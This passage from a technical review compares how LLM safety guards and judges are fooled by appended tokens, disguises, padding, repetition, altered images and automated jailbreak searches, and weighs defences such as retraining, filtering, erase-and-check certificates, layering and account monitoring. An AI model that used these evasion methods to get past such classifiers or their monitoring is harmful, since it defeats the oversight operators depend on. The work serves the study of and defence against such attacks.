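An attacker may not need an edit if the guard handles unfamiliar requests badly. In a test without optimized tokens, Young reported that Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy fell from 91.0% on public prompts to 33.8% on new ones. Young wrote the 145 new prompts, mostly as requests with a professional pretext such as research or corporate security. The ten guards missed an average of 87% of the 28 prompts with a business pretext.

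The two sets contain different proportions of harmless prompts, which distorts the comparison. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, compared with ten of the 145 new ones. A guard that rarely flags anything gets most of the harmless prompts right, so it scores better on the public set.

Young's totals allow a rough correction for the different mix of prompts in the two sets. Llama Guard 3 8B's overall score fell from 51.1% on the public prompts to 24.8% on the new ones, almost entirely because the mix changed. It caught about 21% to 22% of the harmful public prompts and between 19% and 27% of the harmful new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B did catch a much smaller share of the harmful new prompts, between 29% and 36%, compared with about 90% of the harmful public ones.

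The cause of that fall is less certain. Qwen3Guard may have trained on the public prompts or similar ones, or Young's prompts may simply be harder. Some of Young's prompts are also debatable. One printed example asks which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, a question that many policies would allow. With only 145 prompts, the margin of error is about eight percentage points, far too small to explain Qwen3Guard's result.

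In the most recent comparison, *Same Attack, Different Judge*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested much newer judges. They sent identical attacks to five large language models acting as judges, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and to Llama Guard 3 8B and Meta's Prompt Guard 2. They also tested Jev, a commercial judge that returns probabilities for questions set in advance instead of writing text. For each system, they counted only the harmful messages it caught without the attack.

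They also sent the same messages again unchanged. On the moderation task, the five language models changed between 4.8% and 8.6% of their decisions, and Jev changed 1.0%. A flip rate of 5% for one of these language models could therefore be chance. The studies of guards described so far don't report resending unchanged messages to check for this.

Small disguises had little effect on the new judges. When the researchers translated harmful requests into Chinese, between 8% and 14% got past each of the language models and Jev. In a first run, the rate for the language models was 23% to 38%, but this was inflated because the translating model had refused to translate 43% of the requests, so many of the supposed attacks no longer contained the harmful request.

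Li, Huang and colleagues also ran a search that doesn't require access to the weights. It added stock phrases to a message and kept those that moved the judge toward allowing the message, with at most eight queries per message. It succeeded on 11 of 50 requests against GPT-6 Astra and five of 50 against Jev. When the search used only the judge's decision, it succeeded on 14 requests against GPT-6 Astra and four against Jev. The 50 requests were those closest to each judge's threshold, so the success rates for all requests would probably be lower.

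The largest effect came from a single sentence that gave a phishing email an innocent purpose. Llama Guard 3 had caught 52 of 100 phishing emails, but it missed 62% of those when the sentence was added. The sample is small, so the 95% interval is wide (48% to 74%). The sentence had no effect on Jev and flipped at most 28% of the language models' verdicts. In a test with prompt injections, it raised the share that Prompt Guard 2 flagged from about two thirds to all of them. The researchers suggest that a model trained to find injections treats a comment about the text as a sign of an attack. These opposite effects are a reason not to expect attacks to transfer between classifiers with different jobs.

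### One guard, seven rates

Llama Guard 3 8B appears in three of these studies, and its results show why the percentages can't be averaged with the one-token figure.

| Harmful messages counted | Change to the message | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 blatant requests | None | 1% |
| The same 100 requests | Best of five kinds of typo | 20% |
| The same 100 requests | Best of six disguises | 32% |
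| The same 100 requests | One token found with the weights | 54% |
| Young's 935 harmful prompts | None | 78% |
| 100 phishing emails | None | 48% |
| The 52 phishing emails it had caught | One added sentence | 62% |

The miss rate ranges from 1% to 78% depending only on which messages are tested. Most of Young's harmful prompts are jailbreak texts collected online, and some of these may not violate a policy about harmful content, so the 78% may partly reflect disagreement over what the guard should flag. Llama Guard's developers also did not train it to detect phishing.

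The method of counting matters almost as much. The 62% excludes the 48 emails that the guard missed from the start. If the guard still missed those with the sentence added, it would miss 80 of the 100 emails, and Bassani and Sanchez's method would give 80%.

Only the first four rows use the same messages and scoring. In those rows, an attacker without the weights could get 32% of requests past Llama Guard 3 8B, compared with 54% for an attacker with the weights. The attacker without them would need to disguise every keyword and try up to six times per request.

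## Defences: what retraining achieves and what can be proved

An operator can retrain a guard on strings that have fooled it, clean or filter messages before the guard reads them, or have the guard check several versions of each message. Only the last of these gives a guarantee. With two checks per message, a single appended token can't hide any request that the guard would have caught without it. Retraining adds no computation once the guard is running and can stop nearly all strings like those in the training examples, but its effect on new strings has ranged from excellent to harmful.

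### Retraining on strings that worked

As reported earlier, retraining cut Omni-Judge's flip rate from 99.1% to 0.0% on strings found with models of its own family. Li and colleagues fine-tuned it on 10,000 examples. Half were correct answers labelled "Yes". The rest were labelled "No" and included ordinary wrong answers, flipping strings alone, and flipping strings inside plausible solutions.

They then tested the judge on 572 strings found with other model families and not used in training. Each string replaced the whole answer, and a verdict counted as flipped if any of the 572 worked. The table shows how much the results depended on the choice of training strings.

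| Strings used to retrain Omni-Judge | Flip rate on new strings |
|---|---|
| None (no retraining) | 30.4% |
| Pool of 265, sampled as it came | 32.3% |
| Same pool, equal share for each of nine types | 10.0% |
| The 10 that flipped the most prompts | 98.2% |
| 10 spread over the nine types | 4.0% |
| 50 spread less evenly (41 from two types) | 99.9% |
| Zhao and colleagues' 10 strings | 15.0% |

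Sampling the pool as it came didn't help at all on new strings, because a few types of string dominated it. On one benchmark, 99% of the remaining flips came from a single type that the pool didn't contain. Two of the other selections left the judge far more vulnerable to new strings than it had been without retraining, though chance may have played a part, since Li and colleagues trained each of the small selections only once. An operator who tested only on familiar strings would have missed the problem, because the judge with a 98.2% flip rate on new strings had a rate of 1.3% on the pool from its own family.

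Variety mattered much less for Qwen3-30B. Its flip rate on new strings fell from 98.3% to 0.4% after retraining on the plain sample and to 0.6% after retraining on the varied one. When Li and colleagues used the judge to train a small model, the original judge accepted 11,594 empty answers over 20 training runs and the retrained judge accepted 74, although the strings used to retrain it were not chosen to cover empty answers.

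After retraining, Li and colleagues searched again for strings that flip verdicts. On Omni-Judge, 3,954 new strings found with two other models flipped 12.3% of verdicts, close to the earlier 10.0%. A search guided by the retrained judge's own predictions found nothing. For Omni-Judge, this is weak evidence that retraining helped, because even before retraining the same kind of search had found no string that worked on more than one question.

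Zhao and colleagues built a resistant judge, Master-RM, without using any known attack string. They had GPT-4o-mini write step-by-step answers to 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these fragments "No", and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples. Master-RM almost never accepted the team's ten test strings on any of the five benchmarks. Its verdicts still agreed well with human verdicts (kappa 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

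On Li and colleagues' larger pool, Master-RM's flip rate ranged from 2.3% to 9.6% across benchmarks and averaged 5.8%. Multi-sub RM, which has the same base model and ordinary training examples but lacks the 20,000 fragments, ranged from 2.3% to 10.8% and averaged 6.2%. The fragments therefore added little protection against the new strings, and most of Master-RM's resistance to them seems to come from the ordinary training that both judges share.

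### Retraining small classifiers

Xu and colleagues retrained their BERT classifiers mostly on sentences with one word changed. In half of each training batch, they used the gradient to choose the swap most likely to cause an error. The other half mixed unchanged sentences, random swaps, and swaps that inserted a word typical of another category. The table shows the results, where ρ again measures robustness to single-word changes.

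| Task | Success of the one-word attack | ρ, training sentences | ρ, test sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 82.7% → 33.7% | 91.5% → 97.4% | 90.1% → 94.1% |
| Film reviews | 93.5% → 61.8% | 86.4% → 99.8% | 77.2% → 83.1% |
| Sentiment of short sentences | 82.1% → 68.8% | 74.7% → 90.0% | 76.6% → 80.5% |
| Hate speech | 92.1% → 64.4% | 72.6% → 96.6% | 71.4% → 92.5% |

Retraining changed accuracy on unaltered sentences by at most 1.3 points. But on film reviews, the retrained classifier resisted 99.8% of the swaps in sentences it had trained on and only 83.1% in new ones, which means much of the improvement didn't carry over. The attack still succeeded on most sentences in three of the four tasks. Retraining didn't help the smaller DistilBERT on film reviews, where the attack success rate was 73.2% before and 73.4% after.

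Finding optimized strings for training takes a lot of computing. In *Robust Safety Classifier for Large Language Models*, Kim, Derakhshan and Harris (2023) instead trained a small classifier on messages with 10 or 20 random words and punctuation marks appended. They report that the classifier can cut the success of adversarial attacks by up to 60%. Random noise can teach a classifier that the end of a message may be meaningless, but the toy model suggests that it will seldom contain the rare tokens that flip a verdict.

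### A retrained guard against a new search

The most thorough recent test of a retrained guard deals with additions longer than a single token. *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (Kanwat, 2026) studies text that leads a guard to judge a harmless passage instead of the harmful request. As a defence, Kanwat trained Shieldstral, a 3-billion-parameter guard, to score a whole text at least as high as the original guard had scored that text's most harmful part.

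After retraining, kinds of attack left out of the training data got between 0.8% and 1.6% of the requests the guard would otherwise catch past it, down from 75.0%. Performance on ordinary messages hardly changed. The guard caught about 46.5% of harmful messages, compared with 47.1% before, and flagged about 5% of harmless ones, compared with 5.9%.

Kanwat then ran an automated search that tried up to 300 variations per request, guided by the retrained guard's score, and got 47 of 50 requests through. For 26 of those 47, the search also succeeded by adding only ordinary harmless text, without the structure that the training had targeted. GCG with a 20-token suffix succeeded on all 20 of the requests it was tried on. The figure of about 1% therefore applies to an attacker who reuses a fixed set of attacks. Training on suffixes likewise gave Granite Guardian little protection against a new search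 that could add four tokens.

The verdict a guard is trained to give on attacked examples also matters. In one variant, Kanwat trained the guard to give the verdict the original message deserved, regardless of what followed it. This variant resisted the attack almost as well as the main version, but it had learned to ignore the added text. When he attached harmful text to harmless messages in the same format, it flagged 0.8% of them, while the main version flagged all of them.

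A simpler defence, which needs no training, flags any text containing structure that resembles the guard's own prompt. Kanwat's detector for this still let 23.2% of the attacks through because its list of patterns was incomplete. It also flagged 54.8% of a set of harmless forms, chat logs and question-and-answer lists. The guard alone flagged 5.8% of that set, and the two together flagged 58.6%. When harmless messages contained the imitated structure, 87.5% triggered a flag, so the detector responds to format rather than harm.

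Retraining has a similar drawback on some guards. On the smallest Llama Guard 3, it raised the false-alarm rate on harmless text with imitated structure from 2.4% to 22.5%. Kanwat doesn't know why the increase was so much larger than on Shieldstral.

### Cleaning and filtering the input

Input cleaning removes chat markup, control characters and unusual spacing before the classifier reads the text. It can work when those features cause the flips, and Li and colleagues found that they cause most of Omni-Judge's. Qwen3-30B is also vulnerable to ordinary words, which cleaning does not remove, and its flip rate was 96% before cleaning and 97% after.

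Another defence filters out improbable text. A language model estimates the probability of each token given the text before it, and the filter rejects the message if its perplexity is too high. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average of −ln(probability) over all tokens, so it is 30 if every token has a probability of 1 in 30.

This works better on long suffixes than on one token. Take an invented message of 40 tokens with a perplexity of 30, and append one token with a probability of one in a million:

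perplexity = exp((40 × ln 30 + ln 1,000,000) / 41) ≈ 39

A filter could hardly detect this increase, because perplexity varies far more than that between ordinary messages. Twenty such tokens would raise the perplexity to about 970. A filter could examine each token separately, but surnames, typing errors and product codes can be just as improbable. Kim and colleagues point out that nobody had examined how these filters perform on real inputs with numbers and code, and that no single threshold seems to suit every kind of text.

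A probable token gets past either kind of filter. Li and colleagues' strings had perplexities between 1 and 100, compared with a million or more for strings from gradient-based methods. An attacker can also include the filter in the search, as Chen and colleagues did with a chat model.

Another option is to have a language model paraphrase the message, which tends to drop meaningless additions. According to Kim and colleagues, this stops suffix attacks but makes the answers noticeably worse and can double the cost of running the system. An operator could protect the quality of the answers by sending the paraphrase only to the guard and the original to the chat model, but the guard's verdict would then depend on whether the paraphrase kept the harmful request.

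### Erase-and-check

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, proposed a method that needs no knowledge of the added token. They call it erase-and-check, and it works with any classifier that can label a text as harmful. For additions of up to *d* tokens at the end, it has three steps:

1. The classifier checks the message as it arrived.
2. The software removes the last token and the classifier checks the rest, then the software removes another, and so on until *d* tokens are gone.
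3. The system blocks the message if the classifier flagged any version.

Suppose the classifier flags a burglary request but labels it "safe" once an attacker appends a certain token. With *d* = 1, the first check misses the request. The system then deletes the added token and checks the original request, which the classifier flags, so the system blocks the message. The same happens with every other token in the vocabulary, because the second check never includes the added token.

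This is a certificate, a proof that no edit of a stated kind and size can change a verdict. Kumar and colleagues state it as an inequality between averages over a set of harmful messages *P*, where α is the addition and a flag counts as 1:

average of erase-and-check(*P* + α) ≥ average of classifier(*P*), for every α of at most *d* tokens

The right-hand side is the classifier's detection rate on unaltered messages. The certified detection rate therefore equals this clean rate and can be measured without running an attack. With Llama 2 as the classifier, it was 92% on 520 harmful prompts. With a fine-tuned DistilBERT, it was 100% on 120 prompts from the same set, but this was an easy test because the classifier had been trained on other prompts from that set.

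The exhaustive search described earlier can also prove that no single token flips a verdict, but it takes 128,000 runs per message, while erase-and-check takes two. Erase-and-check needs so few because it has to guard only against harmful messages passing as safe. Kumar and colleagues see little reason for anyone to disguise a harmless message as a harmful one.

Bassani and Sanchez didn't test this method, but it would have kept the average miss rate on their prompts at or below the 7.1% they measured without an added token.

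| Tokens appended | Checks per message | Average miss rate measured | Highest possible with erase-and-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 44.5% | 7.1% |
| 2 | 3 | 77.7% | 7.1% |
| 4 | 5 | 96.0% | 7.1% |

For Llama Guard 3 8B, two checks would limit misses to one in 100, compared with the 54 in 100 that the search achieved. This limit assumes that removing tokens restores the original text exactly.

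### The cost in false alarms

Every additional check is another chance to flag a harmless message. If each check has a 1% false alarm rate and the errors are independent, two checks block 1 − 0.99² ≈ 2.0% of harmless messages.

The numbers get much worse if the token could be anywhere. For a message that arrives with 40 tokens, the system has to check the whole message and 40 versions with one token missing:

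share of harmless messages blocked = 1 − 0.99^41 ≈ 34%

| Additions covered in a 40-token message | Checks | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One token at the end | 2 | 2% |
| Up to four tokens at the end | 5 | 5% |
| One token anywhere | 41 | 34% |
| Up to two tokens anywhere | 821 | almost 100% |
| Up to four tokens anywhere | 102,091 | almost 100% |

To keep the total false alarm rate at 1% across 41 checks, the classifier would need a rate of about one in 4,000 per check. The number of checks also grows with the length of the text, so covering one adversarial token anywhere in a 1,000-token conversation takes 1,001 checks.

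The true false alarm rate is probably lower than the table suggests, because versions that differ by one token tend to get the same verdict. If the errors coincided completely, 41 checks would cause no more false alarms than one. Kumar and colleagues tested DistilBERT on 120 harmless prompts, removing every possible block of up to 10 consecutive tokens. It passed 98.3% of the prompts, compared with 100% when it checked only the full message. With a sample of 120, the real false alarm rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 6%. The researchers had also trained this classifier on harmless prompts with tokens removed. Llama 2, which had no such training, got worse quickly as the number of versions grew.

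Some of these false alarms are unavoidable, however good the classifier is. Erase-and-check blocks a programmer's question, "How do I kill a child process", because a good classifier will flag "How do I kill a child", which is left when the last word is erased. Any other method that certified the shorter question against every appended token would also have to block the programmer's question, because "process" is one of those tokens. The certificate covers all additions of a given size, including those that make the request harmless. Such additions are not flips, because a flip by definition leaves the request intact.

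Computing time is less of a problem with a small classifier. DistilBERT took 0.02 seconds to check a prompt once and about 0.3 seconds to recheck it with each block of up to 30 tokens removed in turn. Guarding against adversarial tokens scattered through the prompt took 4.6 seconds for up to four tokens and 28 seconds for six.

Kumar and colleagues also tested faster versions that carry no guarantee. One checks a random 30% of the shortened messages and caught more than 90% of prompts with GCG suffixes. Another repeatedly deletes the token whose removal makes the message look most harmful, and caught more than 94% after nine deletions. They optimized the suffixes against the classifier alone, so an attacker who searched against the whole procedure might do better. Neither shortcut is useful against a single appended token, because the full method then needs only one extra check.

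### What the certificate leaves out

The proof treats the message and the addition as two separate lists of tokens, but a user sends text. The tokenizer may merge the first characters of the addition with the last word of the request, so removing that token also removes part of the request. It may also split the attacker's single token into two or three, so that removing one token (*d* = 1) is not enough. An operator can allow for splitting by removing a few more tokens. Removing characters one at a time would also solve the merging problem, but it would require more checks. Kumar and colleagues have the classifier read each shortened version as text, which covers an insertion that splits a word, provided the remaining pieces join up again.

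An attacker who knows *d* can add more than *d* tokens. The operator can respond by raising *d*, which adds only one check per extra token when the tokens come at the end of a message, but soon requires too many checks to be practical when they can appear in the middle.

Rewording is a more serious gap because it needs no additional effort from the attacker. Erase-and-check guarantees nothing against edits such as the typos, disguised keywords and euphemisms in Bassani and Sanchez's other tests, because they change or remove parts of the request that deleting tokens can't restore.

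The certificate also does not help with requests that the classifier already misses. On Young's harmful prompts, for example, Llama Guard 3 8B would have a certified detection rate of only 22%.

### Certificates from 2026

Researchers have since tried other kinds of proof, but none seems to provide a certificate against added tokens for a widely used guard. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) adapts randomized smoothing, which certifies image classifiers by adding random noise to the image many times. Such noise has no clear meaning for words, so the framework removes tokens at random instead. It is meant to protect the language model that writes the answers and doesn't certify a separate guard.

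In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) did examine classifiers. They trained three, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, and collected the final hidden states for 10,000 toxic texts. They then drew a box around these states and looked for the point in it with the lowest margin. This point is easy to find because the last step of the classifier is a weighted sum. Each entry of the hidden state takes its smallest value in the box if its weight is positive and its largest if its weight is negative. If the margin is above the threshold even at this point, the classifier flags everything in the box.

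None of the three classifiers passed, whether Kezins and colleagues used one box or several smaller ones. This is less alarming than it sounds, because several of the toxic texts already scored far below the threshold. The single box contains all of those texts, so a classifier fails the test if it already misses even one of them.

They also fitted bell-shaped distributions to the hidden states and calculated what share of each distribution the classifier would flag. At the threshold that best balanced misses and false alarms, that share was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. A lower threshold raised BERT's share to 100%, but also flagged 59 of 100 harmless texts.

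These percentages can't be compared with Kumar and colleagues' 92%. Kezins and colleagues verify only the last step of the classifier, and their method doesn't determine which hidden states an added token can produce. A token could move a harmful message outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply.

### Vassilev's proof

A proof published in 2026 by Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, might seem to rule out certificates entirely. It shows that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt exists that gets the AI system to disregard them. According to Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*, the proof builds on Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorems, which showed that a system with a finite number of rules has limits on what it can prove within itself. Vassilev's result still applies after another guardrail is added, because the set is still finite.

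The two proofs are compatible because they cover different sets of prompts. Kumar and colleagues start with a request that the classifier flags and prove that no addition of up to *d* tokens will get it through. Vassilev proves that, among all possible prompts, at least one gets through. That prompt can be a rewording, a longer addition, or a request that the classifier never flagged. Both results apply to Kumar and colleagues' Llama 2 system. It is a finite set of guardrails with a valid certificate, and it still missed 8% of unaltered harmful prompts.

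Vassilev's result also gives no method for finding the prompt and no estimate of how long a search would take. It presumably concerns guardrails that let useful messages through, since no prompt can get past a guardrail that blocks everything. An operator can't conclude from it that a particular guardrail is easy to defeat, or that one appended token is enough to defeat it.

Vassilev recommends constant testing by teams who look for new attacks, an update after each discovery, and preparations to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. Help Net Security quotes him as aiming for a state in which "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources." Erase-and-check makes new exploits harder to find by a known amount, but only for one kind of edit. The effect of an update is harder to predict. Retraining Omni-Judge on ten effective strings raised its flip rate on unfamiliar ones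 from 30.4% to 98.2%.

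## Tests of whole systems: what a flipped verdict leads to

A message that gets past an input gate causes harm only if the language model behind the gate interprets the message correctly and complies, and the answer then passes any output gate. Most of the studies described so far measure only the guard's verdict. The few that also test what happens afterward show that the edit that most often gets past a guard doesn't necessarily produce the most harmful answers.

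### Repeated and padded prompts

*Overflip* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested nine small guards that detect jailbreaks and prompt injections. It repeated each of 100 short malicious prompts in full, rather than adding a token, until the guard's verdict changed. Repetition flipped at least one verdict from malicious to harmless on five of the nine guards. On those five, it flipped the verdicts on 8% to 92% of the prompts.

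Developers often train such guards on texts of at most 512 tokens, and the verdicts typically changed only once the input reached several thousand. He and colleagues suspect the cause is a method that some guards use to represent the distance between tokens, because it lumps distant positions together. Their evidence is mixed. They describe three guards that use the method as the most vulnerable, but one of the three had the lowest flip rate of the five (8%), while a guard outside the group flipped on 39% of prompts. They also inferred which guards use the method from the guards' behaviour, not from documentation. Cutting every input to 512 tokens would stop simple repetition from working, but the guard would then miss anything harmful later in the text.

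In a second experiment, He and colleagues started with 92 prompts that one guard, Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2, had caught. They compared repetition with two other edits, adding harmless sentences (padding) and shuffling the words, and sent the prompts that then got past the guard to two language models. The table shows the main results as published.

| Edit | Prompts that got past the guard | Harmful answers from GPT-4.1 mini | Harmful answers from Llama 3.1 8B |
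|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 71 | 41 | 33 |
| Padding | 92 | 28 | 6 |
| Shuffling | 9 | 4 | 0 |

Padding got every prompt past the guard, and repetition got 77% past. GPT-4.1 mini then misunderstood 23 padded prompts that it had accepted in their original form, but only two such prompts after repetition. Repetition led to harmful answers from GPT-4.1 mini more often, at 45% against 30% for padding, although the guard's miss rate alone would have made padding look more dangerous.

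The figure of 33 for Llama 3.1 8B appears to be a mistake. In the paper's detailed results, 33 is the number of prompts that Llama refused both before and after repetition. The other figures in the table count prompts accepted both times, which for Llama is 13. With that figure, repetition still did better than padding, by 13 to 6. The guard's flip rate is also inconsistent, at 92% in the first experiment and 77% in the second.

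The term "harmful answers" can also overstate the results, because He and colleagues counted a prompt as accepted if the model went along with at least part of it, even if it produced nothing dangerous.

The detailed results also show that the guard reduced the number of successful prompts even under attack. Without a guard, 63 of the 92 prompts would have succeeded against GPT-4.1 mini, which accepted them as originally written. With the guard in place and the attacker using repetition, 44 succeeded, including three that the model had not accepted in their original form. For Llama 3.1 8B, the number fell from 26 to 18.

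### How much an attack spoils the answer

An added token should interfere with the language model's understanding much less than padding does. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured such interference in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, testing 28 jailbreaks on five of Anthropic's Claude models. They compared each model's accuracy with and without the jailbreak on multiple-choice questions, mostly in biology, which stood in for harmful requests. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while the more capable Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning effort, lost 7.7%.

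Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks put the question into a cipher, which the weaker models often couldn't decode. The loss also grew with the number of tokens a jailbreak added (rank correlation 0.69), and GCG suffixes caused almost no loss on any of the models. Zhu and colleagues didn't test jailbreaks that add only one token, but these would presumably cause even less loss.

Two attacks that Cunningham and colleagues tested on the older Claude Opus 4 lowered its accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and 49% with the other. Losses of that size might once have reassured a developer with an imperfect safety classifier. Zhu and colleagues advise against relying on such losses in a safety case, a developer's documented argument that a system is safe enough to release.

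These accuracy tests don't measure whether a model would agree to a harmful request. There is no particular reason to expect a token chosen to flip a guard's verdict to also weaken the language model's refusals. A model that would refuse the original request will probably still refuse it with one more token at the end, so the attacker would need a second method to get an answer.

### The arithmetic of layers

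Suppose an input gate misses 44.5% of harmful requests, the average for one optimized token, and an output gate misses 44.5% of harmful answers. Suppose also that the language model would comply with 20% of the requests, an invented figure. If the three failures are independent, the share of requests that lead to a harmful answer reaching the user is

0.445 × 0.20 × 0.445 ≈ 0.040

or about 4%. Two mediocre gates and an imperfect model would together stop 96% of the requests.

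Failures are unlikely to be independent, though, because some requests are easier to get through every layer. Suppose half the requests are mildly worded and half are blunt. Each gate misses 80% of the mild ones and 9% of the blunt ones, so its average is still 44.5%. Then 64% of the mild requests and 0.8% of the blunt ones get past both gates, which is 32% overall, compared with 20% if the gates failed independently. If the model also complies with 35% of the mild requests and 5% of the blunt ones, its average is still 20%, but 11% of all requests get through every layer.

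Two gates can also share a specific flaw, for example when the operator uses the same guard for both. If the output gate misses every request that the input gate missed, it adds no protection and the share rises to 8.9%. In the worst case, both gates miss every request that the model would answer.

| Assumption | Share of requests that succeed |
|---|---|
| All three failures are independent | 4.0% |
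| Mild requests are easier to get past both gates | 6.5% |
| The model also complies more often with mild requests | 11.2% |
| The output gate misses everything the input gate missed | 8.9% |
| All three layers fail on the same requests as far as possible | 20.0% |

A miss rate of 44.5% at the output gate is probably too high for a single added token. The token is in the user's message, so a gate that checks only the answer doesn't process it unless the language model repeats it. In Bassani and Sanchez's test, the average miss rate for unaltered requests was 7.1%. If the output gate missed harmful answers at that rate, the result assuming independence would be 0.6%.

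A gate that checks the answer together with the request is exposed to the token, but it can also catch answers whose meaning is clear only from the request. Cunningham and colleagues adopted this design after attackers got the language model to write its answers in coded language. Their testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the old pair of separate gates, and two in 226,000 attempts on the new design. The rate fell by about half, but this is weak evidence that the new design is better. At the old rate, 226,000 attempts would produce about four vulnerabilities on average, and two or fewer about a fifth of the time by chance alone.

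Operators can make shared failures less likely by combining different kinds of classifier. Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of their linear probe and a separate classifier were more independent of each other than the errors of two separate classifiers. For suspicious exchanges, their production system adds the two scores, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45.

A weighted sum doesn't protect in the same way as two gates in a row. In an invented example with the threshold at zero, both margins start at 2. An added token lowers the classifier's margin to −3 and leaves the probe's unchanged:

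0.55 × 2 + 0.45 × (−3) = −0.25

The exchange passes, although the probe alone would have blocked it. A rule that blocked whenever either score was positive would have stopped it, but it would also have blocked every harmless exchange that either classifier flagged by mistake.

These calculations use fixed miss rates, but an attacker can adapt to the layers. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) attacked the layers of an open-source system in stages and obtained harmful answers to 71% of requests, whereas the best standard attack obtained none. When they prepared the staged attack on a substitute system, they obtained harmful answers to 33%.

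### Access and repeated attempts

Someone who downloads a guard can test every token in its vocabulary on their own computer without any operator finding out. If a company runs the same guard with the same instructions, the attacker's first message to that company may already contain a token that works.

The operator of a hosted gate can record every message an attacker uses to test it. In the toy model, a random token flips a verdict with a margin of 4 about once in 31,600 tries, and the gate would flag nearly all the tries before that. If the operator suspends an account after ten flagged messages, the attacker has about a 0.03% chance of success per account and would need about 3,200 accounts on average.

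Most ordinary users would never reach that limit. At a false alarm rate of 0.05%, a person who sends 1,000 messages triggers half a false alarm on average. But a virologist whose legitimate questions resemble forbidden ones might trigger a flag on 5% of messages, or 50 in 1,000, and lose her account under the same rule. An operator could distinguish her from an attacker running a blind search by comparing the flagged messages with one another. The attacker's messages repeat the same request with different endings, while the virologist's are all different.

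More sophisticated searches against hosted gates also leave a large record of queries. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports an automated attack that took about 660,000 queries against Anthropic's classifiers and 800,000 against OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. The institute used accounts exempt from bans, and it recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many messages. These counts can't be compared with the toy model's 31,600 because the institute's attack searched for longer text that works on many different questions.

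Monitoring is less effective if the attacker first searches for tokens on a similar guard that can be downloaded. If each token found this way had a 3% chance of working on the hosted gate, the attacker would need about 33 tries on average, and an operator who looked only for thousands of flagged messages wouldn't notice. The real chance is unknown because nobody seems to have published how often single tokens transfer between guards.

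### Harmless content that gets blocked

An attacker can also try for a reverse flip, where an edit makes a guard call harmless content unsafe. Shi, Yin and colleagues tested this on four guards that check images together with text (*The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, 2026). In their scenario, an attacker makes tiny changes to ordinary photos and posts them online. Other people download the photos and use them in legitimate requests, which the guard then blocks.

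Shi and colleagues changed each colour value by at most 16 steps on its 255-step scale, and used the guard's weights to search for the changes. They paired the altered photos with realistic requests that the search hadn't used. Each guard wrongly blocked between 75.6% and 85.9% of the altered photos, compared with at most 0.4% of the originals. The attacker could also choose which category of violation the guard reported. When the search aimed for violent crime, one guard gave about 80% of the photos that label.

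Simple image processing helped only a little. With the limit on changes halved, smoothing each photo before the check reduced the attack's success rate on Llama Guard 3 Vision from 78.4% to 61.4%, and JPEG compression reduced it to 71.2%.

Photos altered to fool one guard fooled another only 0.7% to 3.7% of the time. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the guards' different image encoders, the components that turn a picture into numbers. An attacker would therefore need to know which guard a service uses and have its weights. The result also supports layering different guards, since the same altered photo rarely fooled even two guards from the same project. It may not hold for text guards, because developers have fine-tuned many of them from the same few language models.

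There seems to be no published rate for reverse flips caused by a single text token. The toy model is symmetric, though, so a harmless message with a margin of −4 would also have about four tokens that push it over the threshold. People would probably notice a strange token in a message they typed, but not in a long document they asked an assistant to summarize.

Erase-and-check doesn't protect against reverse flips, because a flag on the full message is enough to block it. They also make account monitoring riskier. If a popular photo or document triggers the guard, innocent people who use it repeatedly will collect flags, and an automatic rule may suspend them.

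### Gates at frontier laboratories

Anthropic's published classifiers cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues describe the production system that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is also trained to refuse harmful requests. In a trial on live traffic in December 2025, the probe sent 5.5% of exchanges to the second classifier. Anthropic puts the additional computation at about 1%. It also reports that government institutes in the United States and Britain tested several earlier versions before release.

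Cunningham and colleagues tested robustness by asking people to find a single method that would get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. In about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours, the testers found one high-risk vulnerability, a method that worked on more than five of the questions. An answer counted if it met at least half as many of the grading criteria as an unprotected model's answer did.

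One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is not a miss rate, because most of the attempts were steps in developing an attack, and a finished attack can be reused on many questions. The rate is also very imprecise because it is based on a single event. Its 95% interval runs from nearly zero to 0.028 per thousand attempts, which includes the rate of 0.019 for the older system with separate gates.

Four months after Cunningham and colleagues published, Zhu and colleagues reported a much less favourable result from running UK AISI's automated attack against Anthropic's deployed classifiers. They tested the resulting attack on 25 harmful biology prompts. Depending on which Claude model wrote the answers, 92% to 100% of the exchanges got past the latest classifier, and the models lost less than 5% of their accuracy. The low discovery rate among human testers evidently didn't predict how well the classifiers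 would withstand an automated search.

This result doesn't include the effect of account bans, because Zhu and colleagues recorded only the classifier's verdicts. UK AISI also says that Anthropic and OpenAI have developed protections against this attack, and that carrying it out takes considerable expertise.

The other jailbreaks in the same comparison succeeded far less often. A few got past the classifier more than half the time, and the rest almost never did. The collection included GCG suffixes, so it offers the closest published comparison to a token attack on this classifier. But those suffixes were all ready-made, so the results don't show what a new search against the classifier itself would find.

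OpenAI's main concern with its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, is cyberattacks. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the protections around the model, which is the first the company rates as having critical cybersecurity capabilities. OpenAI trains the model to refuse, runs classifiers around it, and later checks its records for abuse. It also makes the model refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers higher risk.

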